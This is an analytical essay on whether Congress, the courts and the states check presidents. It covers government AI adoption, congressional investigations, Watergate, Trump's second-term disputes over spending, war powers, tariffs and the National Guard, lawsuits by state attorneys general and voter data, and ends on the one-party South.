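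Those who expect the executive to gain most from AI also assume that it will adopt the technology quickly and competently. Rozenshtein cites a ninefold increase in one year in the number of federal uses of generative AI. Yet GAO found that the Internal Revenue Service, which has used AI for years, had nobody responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration did not consistently disclose its uses of AI to the public, as required. The finding shows that an auditor can still detect such a lapse, but also that outsiders cannot rely on agencies' own lists.

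Poor management may hinder a president's control less than it hinders an auditor's work. A president who wants fewer asylum approvals can get them from a crude model that makes many errors, as long as the errors are refusals. An auditor who publishes one false accusation gives every agency a reason to dismiss the next report. Careful human review is therefore sensible for GAO and the Congressional Research Service, but it means they will probably adopt AI more slowly than an official who is willing to accept mistakes that harm other people.

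Tight budgets add to the delay. GAO told Congress that its budget had been flat since fiscal 2024 and that it needed to cut staff even if it received the 5.9 percent increase it had requested for fiscal 2027. AI might let fewer auditors do the same work, but people must still inspect sites, interview witnesses and check the model's findings. Congress sets GAO's budget, so it cannot blame the president alone if its auditors fall behind.

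Those who want to equip Congress and the courts with AI tools assume that these branches will use them against the president. Rozenshtein doubts this, since Congress and the courts "may understand AI but still defer to the executive", and he expects both parties to want presidential power when they hold it. In June 2025 a Republican-led committee with broad powers to investigate federal agencies held a hearing on AI in government. Its members promoted adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary obstacles" to support Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Congress Must Ensure the Federal Government Has Tools to Deploy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Democrats will lead the committee from January 2027. If it then begins to demand the instructions and test results behind agencies' AI systems, using much the same software as before, that will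 suggest it had mainly lacked the will to ask for them.

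## Do Congress and the courts check a president of their own party?

Legislators may have the software, documents and subpoena power they need to check a president and still not do it. If they defend their chamber, a president who takes power from Congress should meet resistance whichever party controls it, but if they defend their party, he should meet it mainly under divided government. Political scientists have tested these predictions by counting investigations and uses of military force. Donald Trump's second term adds almost two years of evidence from a period when he claimed new powers over spending, trade and war while his own party controlled both chambers.

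### Counting investigations

The political scientist David Mayhew made the first systematic test in *Divided We Govern* (1991). For 1946 to 1990, he found about thirty congressional inquiries into alleged misconduct in the executive branch that reached the front page of the New York Times on 20 or more days. They were about as common under unified government as under divided government. Some of those under unified government were serious, such as Republican senator Joseph McCarthy's hunt in 1953 and 1954 for communists in the administration of Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican president.

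Mayhew's result fits Madison's view, but his list counts an inquiry that barely passed the threshold the same as Watergate, which filled newspapers for more than a year. His period also includes decades when conservative Southern Democrats often sided with Republicans, so a Democratic president could expect trouble from Democratic committee chairs. In 2008 Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz measured how intense each inquiry on Mayhew's list was and, unlike him, found more investigating under divided government.

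David Parker and Matthew Dull reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of investigations from 1947 to 2004. They recorded the number of investigations and the days and pages each one took up. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), they found that investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government, but only in the House. Congress also investigated popular presidents less. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, a study of House committees over the same years, adds that committees that mainly distribute benefits investigated less than those that had given agencies broad discretion. Members who want an agency's grants for their districts have reason to stay on good terms with it.

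The best evidence about motive comes from *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, which compares the Senate with the House before and after the Seventeenth Amendment. The amendment, ratified in 1913, let voters rather than state legislatures choose senators and left House elections unchanged. Afterward, the Senate became much more likely to investigate the executive under divided government. Senators had the same institution to defend before and after, so the increase suggests that they were thinking about voters.

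Two findings complicate the party explanation. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that earlier studies traced oversight to policy conflict between the branches, but they argue that a newly unified government also has reason to investigate, because it can revisit what agencies did under a previous president of the other party. Some hearings under unified government therefore target a former president of the other party, so a simple count will overstate how much a party checks its own president. For Brookings (2016), the scholar Paul Light reviewed the 100 most significant investigations of executive failures between 1945 and 2012 and concluded that other factors predicted a good investigation better than divided government did. His list includes inquiries that presidents ordered and omits failures that nobody investigated, which are the main concern under unified government.

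Counts of hearings also miss abuses that presidents avoid because they expect an investigation. A low count could reflect either a cautious president or an obedient majority in Congress.

### What an investigation costs a president

A committee cannot order a president to change a policy, but it can make him less popular. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, measured this effect from 1953 to 2006. They searched summaries of congressional hearings and found 3,507 hearings that involved specific allegations of misconduct in the executive branch. They set aside another 9,761 routine oversight hearings, which had no measurable effect on a president's approval.

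Kriner and Schickler then compared the number of days of investigative hearings in each of 636 months with the president's approval rating. Low approval could also lead to more investigations, so they used only the variation in hearings that they could predict from how many days Congress was in session. The calendar strongly affects how many hearings committees hold, and they saw no reason why it would otherwise affect approval. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a Congress in session also produces budget fights and failed bills, which may hurt a president too.

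They estimated that raising the number of hearing days in a month from 0 to 20 lowers the president's approval by about 2.5 percentage points, after controlling for the economy, wars and major events. In their model, 86 percent of each month's approval carries over into the next, so about half of a one-month drop would remain after four or five months, and steady hearings would do more damage than a single burst.

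Investigations had about the same estimated effect on a president's approval under unified government as under divided government, but the margin of error was wide enough to hide a large difference in either direction. Also, a president's allies may investigate him only when a scandal is too big to ignore, in which case the scandal itself could explain the fall in approval.

Kriner and Schickler ran an experiment in April 2011 to separate the two. They showed 1,167 American adults mock news stories about new greenhouse gas rules under Barack Obama. At the time Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, so the researchers could plausibly attribute the same charge of abuse of power to a committee of either party. The results were as follows:

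| Source of the charge | Obama's approval |
|---|---|
| No charge | 48 percent |
| "Some political observers" | 47 percent |
| Republican House committee | 5.5 points lower than with no charge |
| Democratic Senate committee | 8 points lower than with no charge |

The charge hurt Obama only when a committee made it, and it seems to have hurt him most when his own party controlled the committee. The sample was young, and only 16 percent called themselves Republicans, so many participants were hearing from the party they trusted. Still, the finding helps explain why allies avoid investigations. Their criticism is more believable, so it does their president more harm, and his unpopularity then hurts them at the next election. Kriner and Schickler quote Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman, who complained that a Republican-controlled House committee had heard five hours of testimony on the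 torture at Abu Ghraib prison, though the House had heard 140 hours on whether Bill Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list.

### How Richard Nixon lost his party

Watergate is the usual example of a president whose own party turned on him. But it began under divided government, and Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress throughout. In June 1972, men working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices. The following February, the Senate voted 77 to 0 to set up an investigating committee. Republicans voted for the inquiry, but Democrats chaired the committees that ran it.

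In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved three articles of impeachment against President Nixon. Six of its 17 Republicans voted for the article on obstruction of justice, and seven voted for the one on abuse of power, which included using the Internal Revenue Service against opponents. Only two supported the third article, which charged Nixon with defying the House's subpoenas. The committee also voted 26 to 12 to reject an article about concealing the bombing of Cambodia from Congress, with every Republican and nine Democrats opposed to the article.

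These votes are a problem for the branch theory because the charges that concerned Congress's powers most directly, over evidence and over war, won the least support from the president's party. Republicans who broke with Nixon did so mainly over crimes and the misuse of agencies against citizens. A defender of Madison could answer that the subpoena charge mattered less once the committee had other grounds, and that members had shown their concern for war powers in November 1973, when they passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. That law requires a president to end hostilities within about 60 days unless Congress approves them.

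The ten Republicans who had opposed every article changed their minds only after August 5, when Nixon released a recording of himself approving a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He had given up the recording because of a unanimous Supreme Court ruling, and he had appointed three of the eight justices who took part. On August 7, Republican leaders, including Senator Barry Goldwater, told him that very few senators would vote to acquit him, and he announced his resignation the next day.

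Republicans also had electoral reasons to abandon Nixon. Only about a quarter of the public approved of his performance, and in February 1974 the party had lost a special election for the Michigan House seat that Gerald Ford had held for 25 years. Evidence of a crime and fear of the voters both gave Republicans reason to act, so their effects cannot be separated in this case. The case suggests that a president's party will remove him when the proof is plain and he has become a burden to the party. Both conditions took two years to develop, with his opponents in charge of the inquiry.

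### Money and watchdogs in 2025 and 2026

Trump's second term has tested what happens when the president's allies run the inquiries. In 2025 GAO issued a series of reports on money that the administration had withheld, including funds for Head Start preschools, medical research, electric vehicles, and emergency food and shelter. In September, according to Persuasion, GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had broken the Impoundment Control Act by holding back money at the White House budget office's request.

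GAO met the first condition for a working check by exposing the withholding. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro also had the legal authority to sue, but he left office in December 2025 without doing so. Congress gave him little support. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee had proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half that year, although the cut did not become law.

Trump used both the lawful and the disputed route to cancel spending. In July 2025 Congress approved his request to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid and money for public broadcasting, with nearly all Republicans in favor. At the end of August he proposed canceling about $5 billion more in foreign aid, about a month before the money expired. Budget experts call this late-year tactic a "pocket rescission", and GAO had judged it illegal in 2018. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations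 Committee, called the August proposal a clear violation of the law, but neither chamber voted to stop it.

Groups that expected the aid sued. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued, and the three justices appointed by Democratic presidents dissented. The majority thought that the Impoundment Control Act probably barred the groups' suit. If that view holds, the law that Congress passed to stop Nixon would block the kind of lawsuit that states and cities used against him, and enforcement would depend mostly on the Comptroller General. A year later, *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (Ditch 2026) was still urging Congress to close the gap.

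In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that a 2022 law requires. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, joined the committee's senior Democrat in asking Trump for an explanation. Eight of the dismissed officials sued, and in September a federal judge appointed by Joe Biden ruled the firings unlawful. She did not reinstate the officials, partly because Trump could have given notice and fired them again 30 days later.

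In these disputes, Republicans in Congress wrote letters and criticized the president but did not use the powers that could have forced him to change course. The Senate can hold up nominees, and either chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill the president wants. Grassley was far more stubborn about the custom that lets senators block trial judges in their own states.

Republicans in Congress resisted Trump more when voters were paying attention. In his last column, *Will Congress Assert Itself This Year?*, the former Democratic congressman Lee Hamilton counted the 2025 vote to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein as a sign of independence. Four House Republicans had joined Democrats to force the vote against Trump's wishes. He dropped his opposition when he saw that he would lose, and the bill passed the House by 427 to 1. The vote took no power back from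 the president, but it showed that a few members of his party can defeat him when the majority is narrow and the public is on their side.

### War with Iran

William Howell and Jon Pevehouse examined the same question for military force in *While Dangers Gather* (2007). They counted American uses of force abroad between 1945 and 2000 and compared them with the size of the president's party in Congress. Presidents whose party held more seats began major operations more often. Party strength made little difference to small operations, which are over before opponents can organize. Howell and Pevehouse also identified thousands of foreign crises from news reports and found that presidents with more allies in Congress were more likely to respond with force and did so sooner.

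Congress almost never voted to stop these operations, so the effect must come from presidents who held back because they expected trouble. The comparison cannot show what any one president would have done with a different Congress, but it suggests that the opposition restrains presidents most before a war begins.

On February 28, 2026, under unified government, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran without a vote in Congress. Democrats tried repeatedly to pass a resolution ending American involvement, and in June they succeeded in both chambers. The House passed it by 215 to 208, with four Republicans in favor, and Trump called them "GRANDSTANDERS". The Senate then passed it on the tenth attempt, according to Straight Arrow News' *Senate approves Iran war powers resolution after 10 attempts* (2026).

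In *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, Zengerle (2026) reported that the House and Senate had not both directed a president to withdraw forces since the 1973 war powers law was passed. That is true only of resolutions that do not need the president's signature, because both chambers also passed war powers measures in 2019 and 2020, which Trump vetoed. Republicans controlled the Senate and Democrats the House in those years. Republicans held 53 Senate seats during all four votes below, so the vote counts are easy to compare.

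| Senate vote | Purpose | Republicans in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, 54–46 | End support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen | 7 | Passed the House; vetoed |
| February 2020, 55–45 | Bar hostilities with Iran unless Congress approved | 8 | Passed the House; vetoed |
| June 2026, 50–48 | End hostilities with Iran | 4 | Already through the House; the war went on |
| September 2026, 49–50 | End the war with Iran | 4 | Failed |

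Fewer Republican senators opposed Trump over the Iran war than had opposed him over support for an ally's war and over a conflict that had not yet become a war. Party loyalty had evidently grown stronger. Republicans may instead have supported the Iran war on its merits, or not wanted to weaken the president while he negotiated an end to it. The administration had already argued in June that hostilities had ended in early April.

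The June resolution had little practical effect. Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who sponsored it, insisted it was binding. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argued that war powers resolutions are unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court's 1983 decision against the one-chamber veto supports their claim that Congress cannot give orders without sending a measure to the president, according to East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026).

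Not having to face Republican primary voters again seems to have helped some Republican senators dissent. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted for the June resolution after losing his primary to a candidate Trump endorsed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was not seeking re-election, voted to end the war for the first time in September, as DeCamp reported in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution* (2026). Rand Paul and Lisa Murkowski, who voted yes both times, were not up for re-election. Collins also voted yes both times, but still lost her seat in Maine to a Democrat. Being free of primary voters was not enough on its own, since Cassidy was not among the supporters in September.

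A direct comparison would need Republicans to vote on the same war under a Democratic president. The nearest evidence is hearsay from a columnist in The Jerusalem Post, who wrote that several Republicans had privately told reporters they would have voted to hold a Democratic president to a legal requirement but feared crossing Trump.

### Judges whom the president's party appointed

Federal judges are appointed for life and do not face primaries. If independence makes office-holders resist, judges should be the most likely to rule against a president of the party that appointed them. Franklin Roosevelt or Harry Truman had appointed all nine justices who heard the steel case of 1952, yet six ruled against Truman, including two of his own four appointees.

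The nearest recent parallel is the tariff ruling of February 2026. Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during an emergency. Small importers and a group of states sued, and the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the law did not authorize the tariffs. The majority consisted of the three justices appointed by Democratic presidents and three appointed by Republicans: Chief Justice John Roberts, a George W. Bush appointee, and Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, both Trump appointees.

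In 2023 the Court had ruled by 6 to 3 that another statute did not let Joe Biden cancel student debt. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against the president both times. The other six justices each voted only for the president from the party that had appointed them. The two statutes have different wording, so a justice could reach opposite results in good faith. On this evidence, though, whether the Court checked a president or voted along party lines depended on three of its nine justices.

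The ruling only partly worked. Wheat and Magness (2026) described in August how Trump had begun to revive older trade laws to impose new tariffs (*Trump's tariff 'Plan B' has arrived*). A former Biden adviser says Trump kept most of the tariffs in place this way (*How Congress can give Americans what they want*, The Business Times). The adviser opposes the tariffs, but lawyers who advise companies on trade also conclude that the president retains wide powers to set them.

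The Court has moved in the president's favor on the power to fire officials. In 1935 it held that Congress could protect members of independent commissions from dismissal without good cause. Trump fired several Democratic commissioners in 2025, including Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, and they sued. Anne Applebaum writes in *Congress can check the Supreme Court* that the Court has since overturned its precedent and given the president the right to remove the heads of independent agencies. Later presidents will have the same right, whatever their party.

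One legal theory can explain why the Court ruled against Trump on tariffs but for him on dismissals. The tariff case was about what power Congress had given the president by statute, while the dismissal cases were about what power the Constitution gives him directly. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), Roberts argued that the founders divided legislative power because they feared it, and made the president strong and answerable to voters. A writer in The New Republic calls this bad history and accuses the Court of joining with the president against Congress. The accusation does not fit the tariff ruling well, but the dismissal ruling does deprive Congress of a tool it had used to give agencies some independence from the president.

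Lower courts have resisted the president more often. According to Persuasion, judges threw out the indictments of the former FBI director James Comey and the New York attorney general Letitia James, as well as a subpoena for records of the Federal Reserve chair. Grand jurors, who are private citizens, refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress. These decisions protected particular people from the president without help from his party, though the legal process was often slow.

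### Is Congress weak by choice?

Molly Nixon (2026) offered a different explanation for these failures in *Congress Is Weak by Choice. Can It Change?*, a November commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization. Her first example is a resolution the House passed in April 2025, which declared that no day until the end of September would count as a "calendar day" for the purposes of one law and one presidential action. In September the House extended the period.

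The National Emergencies Act lets a member force a vote on ending an emergency after a set number of calendar days. The House had the power and the facts it needed to act, but Republican leaders spared their members a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs by having the majority vote to stop counting the days. This tactic failed in February 2026, when three Republicans helped defeat another extension of the pause and the House voted to end the emergency Trump had used for tariffs on Canada.

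Congress went further that September. After the Supreme Court ruled that the president lacked a tariff power, Congress gave him a new one in a bill on sanctions against Russia. DeLuca (2026), in *Congress Voted to Expand Presidential Tariff Power*, pointed out that members could no longer honestly tell voters that the resulting tariffs were the president's doing. Daryl Levinson's claim that legislators give power away to avoid blame does not explain this vote very well, since they would have faced less blame if they had done nothing. They may have wanted to punish Russia and thought the president needed the tariffs to do it.

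The Roll Call opinion piece *Congressional power ending with a whimper not a bang* (2026) blames Congress's loss of power on leaders of both parties, who chose not to make the compromises that governing requires. Yuval Levin, a conservative scholar, says Congress is weak because its members want it to be. Brookings' *Supply-side congressional reform?* argues that if members do not want an assertive Congress, they will not use the extra staff and expertise that reformers want to give them.

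The evidence from tariff bills is more mixed. Cato Institute's *A Decade of Bipartisan Attempts at Tariff Reform* counts at least 70 bills and joint resolutions since 2017 that would have limited the president's tariff powers, with 268 members of Congress as sponsors or co-sponsors. Republicans wrote several of the best known during Trump's first term. Bob Corker's 2018 bill, which had eight other Republican co-sponsors, would have required Congress to approve tariffs justified on national security grounds. Republicans also sponsored eight of the ten separate tariff bills under Biden. Sponsorship later became more partisan, but some of these members wanted a stronger Congress, and some challenged a president of their own party.

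Sponsoring a bill is easy, and these bills did not change the tariff laws. Part of the reason is structural. Since the Supreme Court struck down the one-chamber veto in 1983, Congress has needed a new law to take back a power it has delegated, and the president can veto that law.

"Weak by choice" is a good explanation of Congress's inaction where a simple majority could have acted. A majority is enough for committee inquiries, conditions on spending, changes to the House's own procedures and the Senate's treatment of nominees, and Republicans mostly declined to use these tools in 2025 and 2026. It is a poor explanation for the failure to repeal old grants of power, because a majority may want repeal and be unable to achieve it. The choice can also be partisan, as when Republicans chose to stop the calendar for a Republican president. If Molly Nixon is right that members of both parties prefer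 a weak Congress, the new Democratic majorities will also leave many of these tools alone.

### What the 2026 elections change, and what would settle the question

PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reports that Democrats had won at least 258 House seats by November 22, their largest majority since the 1992 election. With 258 seats, they would need at least 32 Republicans to reach the 290 votes required to override a veto in a full House. An override will be even harder in the Senate, where only Paul and Murkowski will remain in January of the five Republicans who voted to end the Iran war in 2026.

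Hindustan Times' *Democrats win US House control, inch closer to Senate majority* (2026) predicts that Democrats, once they take over the House on January 3, 2027, will subpoena records about the president's administration, family and businesses, and about companies that may have received special treatment. In Legal 500's *Post-Election Trade Outlook* (2026), trade lawyers give a similar warning about companies that obtained favorable tariffs. They also expect Trump to use his existing trade powers more aggressively because he will have little chance of passing laws. Divided government may therefore increase both checks on the president and his unilateral action.

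Hearings may hurt Trump less than the average effect Kriner and Schickler found, because his approval was already at a record low before the election and he cannot run again. The Republicans who want to succeed him have more to lose. Spending bills give Democrats more leverage than hearings do, since the president needs Congress to pass them. The former Biden adviser proposes making government funding conditional on an end to the Iran war. If Trump refused, Democrats would have to decide whether to accept a shutdown that voters might blame on them.

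The branch and party theories both predict a burst of investigations in 2027, so the changes Democrats try to make would be better evidence. Democrats could pass a bill against pocket rescissions that takes effect when the next president takes office in January 2029. Nobody knows which party will win that office, so members who want to protect Congress could vote for the bill without helping or hurting a particular president. Trump could sign it without giving up any power himself. Support from most members of both parties would be good evidence of branch rivalry. If Democrats preferred hearings about Trump to limits on his successors, that would support Gregory Elinson's suspicion that an opposition party doesn't want to weaken an office it expects to hold.

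The harder test of Madison's account requires another period of unified government in which the president takes something that plainly belongs to Congress, such as by letting money expire after both chambers have told him to spend it. The facts would have to be public, and a simple majority in one chamber would need a way to respond, such as refusing to confirm his nominees until he released the money. If his own party's majority did so before his popularity collapsed, Madison's account would pass a test that it failed in August 2025.

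That failure is one case, and it involved a president with unusual influence over his party's primaries. Cassidy lost his primary after Trump endorsed his opponent, and Senator John Cornyn of Texas lost his after a feud with Trump. A Democratic president with a Democratic Congress, possible in 2029 at the earliest, would show whether the pattern is specific to Trump or applies to parties in general. The same comparison for the courts will come when the six justices who sided with their own party's presidents over student debt and tariffs hear a similar claim from a president of the other party.

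## Have the states checked Washington, or sheltered abuses of their own?

When Congress declines to check a president, his opponents can turn to the states. State officials have their own voters, courts, money and police, and nobody in Washington can dismiss them. Hamilton and Madison expected them to use that independence to resist an oppressive national government. But for long periods, state governments used it to oppress their own residents while Washington did nothing.

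### Resistance before the Civil War

In the Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions of 1798, two state legislatures declared the Sedition Act, the new law against criticizing the government, unconstitutional. This did little for the newspaper editors tried under the act. No other state endorsed the resolutions, and several northern legislatures answered that courts should judge federal laws. Prosecutors won about ten convictions. Voters ended the prosecutions by giving the presidency and Congress to Jefferson's party, which the resolutions had helped to unite. The law expired in March 1801, and Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it.

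Later state governments used the resolutions for other purposes. South Carolina drew on them in 1832 when it declared federal tariffs void within its borders, though Madison denied that a single state could cancel a federal law. In 1956 Virginia's legislature invoked them against the Supreme Court's ruling that public schools could not segregate children by race.

Northern states achieved more by refusing to help slaveholders recover people who had escaped. In Prigg v. Pennsylvania (1842), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania law that punished people for seizing alleged fugitives, but the main opinion suggested that states did not have to use their own officers to recover them. Massachusetts then barred its officers from arresting alleged fugitives and its jails from holding them. Congress responded with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which had federal commissioners decide the cases.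 A commissioner earned ten dollars for sending a person into slavery and five for releasing one, and the accused could not testify or ask for a jury.

Several states answered the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 with stronger "personal liberty laws" that promised alleged fugitives a lawyer or a jury trial and punished false claims. In 1854 federal troops marched Anthony Burns through Boston to a ship bound for Virginia. Massachusetts tightened its law the next year, and slaveholders recovered no one else from the state under the Act. Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Act unconstitutional and freed an editor who had helped a fugitive escape from jail, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1859. The state laws made enforcement slower, more expensive and more embarrassing, but they could not save a person whom the federal government was determined to seize.

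Slaveholding states usually claimed to defend states' rights, but they wanted a powerful national government to enforce the return of fugitive slaves. When South Carolina seceded in December 1860, its declaration listed northern laws obstructing those returns among its grievances.

### Lawsuits by attorneys general

State attorneys general now lead most of the states' resistance to Washington, in federal court. They learned to work together in cases against companies. In 1998 the tobacco industry agreed to pay $206 billion to settle claims with nearly every state, and attorneys general of both parties still join forces against drug makers and social media platforms. But they seldom cross party lines against the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Versus Trump*, which draws on data from Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University.

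Groups of states filed 76 suits against George W. Bush's administration and 78 against Barack Obama's, according to *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026), a report by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Each president served eight years, so that is about ten suits a year. The figures for the next two presidents, who served four years each, are much higher. The filing counts given below for those two come from Nolette's database, as reported by Cronkite News (2025). The success rates come from Farnsworth and Linford's *Judicial Federalism*, a brief from the National Federalism Commission, which represents states.

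| President | Suits by attorneys general of the other party | Suits by attorneys general of his own party | Success rate of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 155 | 4 | 83 percent |
| Biden | 122 | 8 | 74 percent |
| Trump, second term | More than 150 by November 2026 | None among the 30 that Arizona had joined by November 2025 | About 80 percent |

The last row uses a different count, which includes cases that one state brings alone. It comes from the Progressive State Leaders Committee, a group that supports the Democratic suits. The committee's website listed 136 suits in September 2026. *Raoul says new Democratic AGs will add "bandwidth" to Trump fights* (Miller, 2026) reports that by November the committee counted more than 150, with 80 wins in nearly 100 rulings. Nolette, who counts only suits by groups of states, had nearly 100 by May 2026. In Trump's first term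 the hundredth such suit came early in the fourth year, so the pace is a record by Nolette's method too.

These success rates count a temporary order as a win, so a high rate does not mean that the states have won most of the cases for good. Of the 30 suits that Arizona had joined by November 2025, it had won two and lost two, and in 15 it had persuaded a court to suspend a policy temporarily. A temporary order can still matter a great deal to someone waiting for a grant or a food benefit. The rates also depend on which policies attorneys general choose to challenge and, within limits, which courts they choose. Republicans' 74 percent success rate against Biden is therefore weak evidence about whether his administration broke the law less often than Trump's.

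Party is a better explanation than state interests for which officials sue the federal government. In 2025, Kansas, Kentucky and Pennsylvania had Republican attorneys general and Democratic governors. The governors joined some of the suits against Trump and the attorneys general stayed out, although the money lost to each state was the same for both officials. Washington State has had Democratic attorneys general throughout. The *Federal Litigation Summary* from its Attorney General's Office reports that the state won 55 of the federal cases it filed during Trump's first term and lost two, but lists only 11 cases of any kind after Biden took office.

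Many of these suits do not defend state power. Nolette distinguishes suits that try to block a federal policy from suits that try to force a federal agency to regulate, such as those in which Democratic states pressed Bush's administration to limit greenhouse gases. A state that wins the second kind enlarges the federal government's role. Nolette told Bloomberg that attorneys general favor state power "when it corresponds to their ideological goals" and federal power when that suits them better. He also thinks the suits make national policy harder to carry out, because the party out of power can use them to delay a policy until the next election.

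The law professor Jonathan Adler, whom Farnsworth and Linford quote, objects that states increasingly sue "to fly the flag for their preferred team". Doug Peterson, the former Republican attorney general of Nebraska, which led the successful challenge to Biden's cancellation of student debt, suspects that the number of suits against Trump "overextends the merit". These are fair complaints about motive, but a partisan attorney general can still expose a real abuse, because a judge has to find a legal violation before the state gets anything. Partisanship does more harm when it keeps a state from suing, because a victory has often protected only the states that sued since the Supreme Court limited nationwide court orders in June 2025.

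### Soldiers, money and data

In June 2025 Trump took command of 4,000 soldiers in the California National Guard, a state militia that presidents can call into federal service. He did so over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections and used the soldiers in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Trump relied on an obscure statute instead of the Insurrection Act, which presidents have usually used to send troops against unrest. A trial judge ruled for California, but three appeals judges let the deployment continue and told courts to give the president's reasons great deference.

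Another appeals panel relied on that deference to allow troops in Portland, Oregon. The Justice Department later admitted that some of the data it had given the judges were false. In Illinois, Trump called up 300 of the state's own Guard members and sent 200 from Texas, whose Republican governor approved. They were active for one day before a judge stopped them, according to Shaw Local's *Illinois vs. Trump* (2026).

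On December 23, 2025, the Supreme Court refused by 6 to 3 to lift that judge's order. The Court said the statute probably doesn't let a president use the Guard where he could not lawfully use the regular military, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). Trump then gave up the Chicago plan, and the troops left Los Angeles. In October 2026, the three appeals judges who had first sided with Trump ruled 2 to 1 against him on the California deployment, with one of his appointees in the majority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026).

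Illinois got its court order within days, while California waited 16 months for the ruling that the deployment had been illegal. The cases also contradict Madison's expectation in Federalist No. 46 that the states would stand together against a federal army, because in 2025 a governor supplied soldiers for use in another state. When the Supreme Court ruled, the Illinois Attorney General recalled in *Attorney General Raoul Issues Statement After Supreme Court Denies Stay* (2025) that the founders had thought it impossible for a president to use one state's militia against another.

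The states have made their largest gains in lawsuits over federal funding. On January 27, 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to pause most grants and loans, and 23 states sued the next day. In March 2026 an appeals court largely upheld the order blocking the freeze, which kept nearly $1.4 billion flowing to Arizona's agencies, according to Phoenix New Times' *The latest with all 41 lawsuits Kris Mayes has filed against Trump*. Illinois's attorney general estimates that his suits protected $6.6 billion. The states also challenged new conditions on existing programs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, for example, required states to help with immigration enforcement to receive emergency planning grants, and a federal judge ruled against the agency in September 2025. But in April 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration cancel teacher-training grants and indicated that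 the states should have taken their claim to a special court for federal contract disputes.

The fight over voter data shows most clearly whom the states protect. In 2025 the Justice Department began asking states for their complete voter lists, including dates of birth and partial Social Security numbers. It sued 30 states and the District of Columbia for refusing, according to ProPublica's *How Judges Eviscerated Trump’s DOJ Voter Data Lawsuits* (2026). The department passed the lists it did obtain to the Department of Homeland Security. Officials there had expanded SAVE, a computer program that checks citizenship, and it wrongly flagged some Americans as possible noncitizens, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

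Judges found that the election and civil rights laws the department cited did not entitle it to the lists. The first appeals court to consider the question ruled for Michigan in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information* (2026). By mid-November, all 28 trial courts with active cases had also ruled against the department, according to a lawyer quoted in WHYY's *Judge rejects feds' attempt to obtain Delaware's private voting data*.

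A state's response usually followed its party. In May, Farnsworth and Linford listed twelve states that had handed over their full lists, and Republicans ran elections in all twelve. But Republican officials in Utah and West Virginia supplied only the public version. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, also withheld the private data. He is a Republican who had refused Trump's request in January 2021 to "find" enough votes to reverse the presidential result there. The department sued him, and a court ruled for Georgia on September 30, 2026, according to Bodinson's *United States of America v. Raffensperger*, published on a site that a Democratic lawyer founded.

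By October, 18 states had cooperated fully. Their own officials sent residents' data to Homeland Security, so federal-state conflict did not protect those residents. The private group Common Cause and several voters sued instead. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the policy for both the lists already collected and those still in dispute, and wrote that it had removed American citizens from the rolls in their home states, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*. She ruled about three weeks before the election. In September the Supreme Court had allowed states to keep using SAVE.

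Washington has also used the courts against the states. Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker* lists 37 suits by the administration against state or local laws. State laws that regulate federal agents have fared badly. An appeals court permanently barred California from requiring federal immigration agents to display identification. States can more easily keep their own officers out of a federal operation than regulate federal officers.

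### The one-party South

The bargain of 1877 ended serious federal protection for Black voters in the South, and state governments gradually took the vote away from most of them with poll taxes, literacy tests and whites-only party primaries. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. State power over police and elections made this possible, and Judge Sooknanan defended that same power against the president in 2026.

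The political scientist Robert Mickey, in *Paths Out of Dixie* (2015), classifies the eleven states of the former Confederacy as authoritarian enclaves inside a national democracy. In each, the Democratic Party controlled the government, decided who could vote and used police and courts to punish challengers. He follows South Carolina, Georgia and Mississippi from 1944, when the Supreme Court outlawed the white primary, to the early 1970s. Federal judges, Congress and the national Democratic Party forced all three to change, but the rulers' response depended on how united they were and how well they controlled local officials. South Carolina's leaders gave way in an orderly manner that kept investors in the state. Mississippi's leaders resisted with more violence, which damaged the state's reputation and cost it money.

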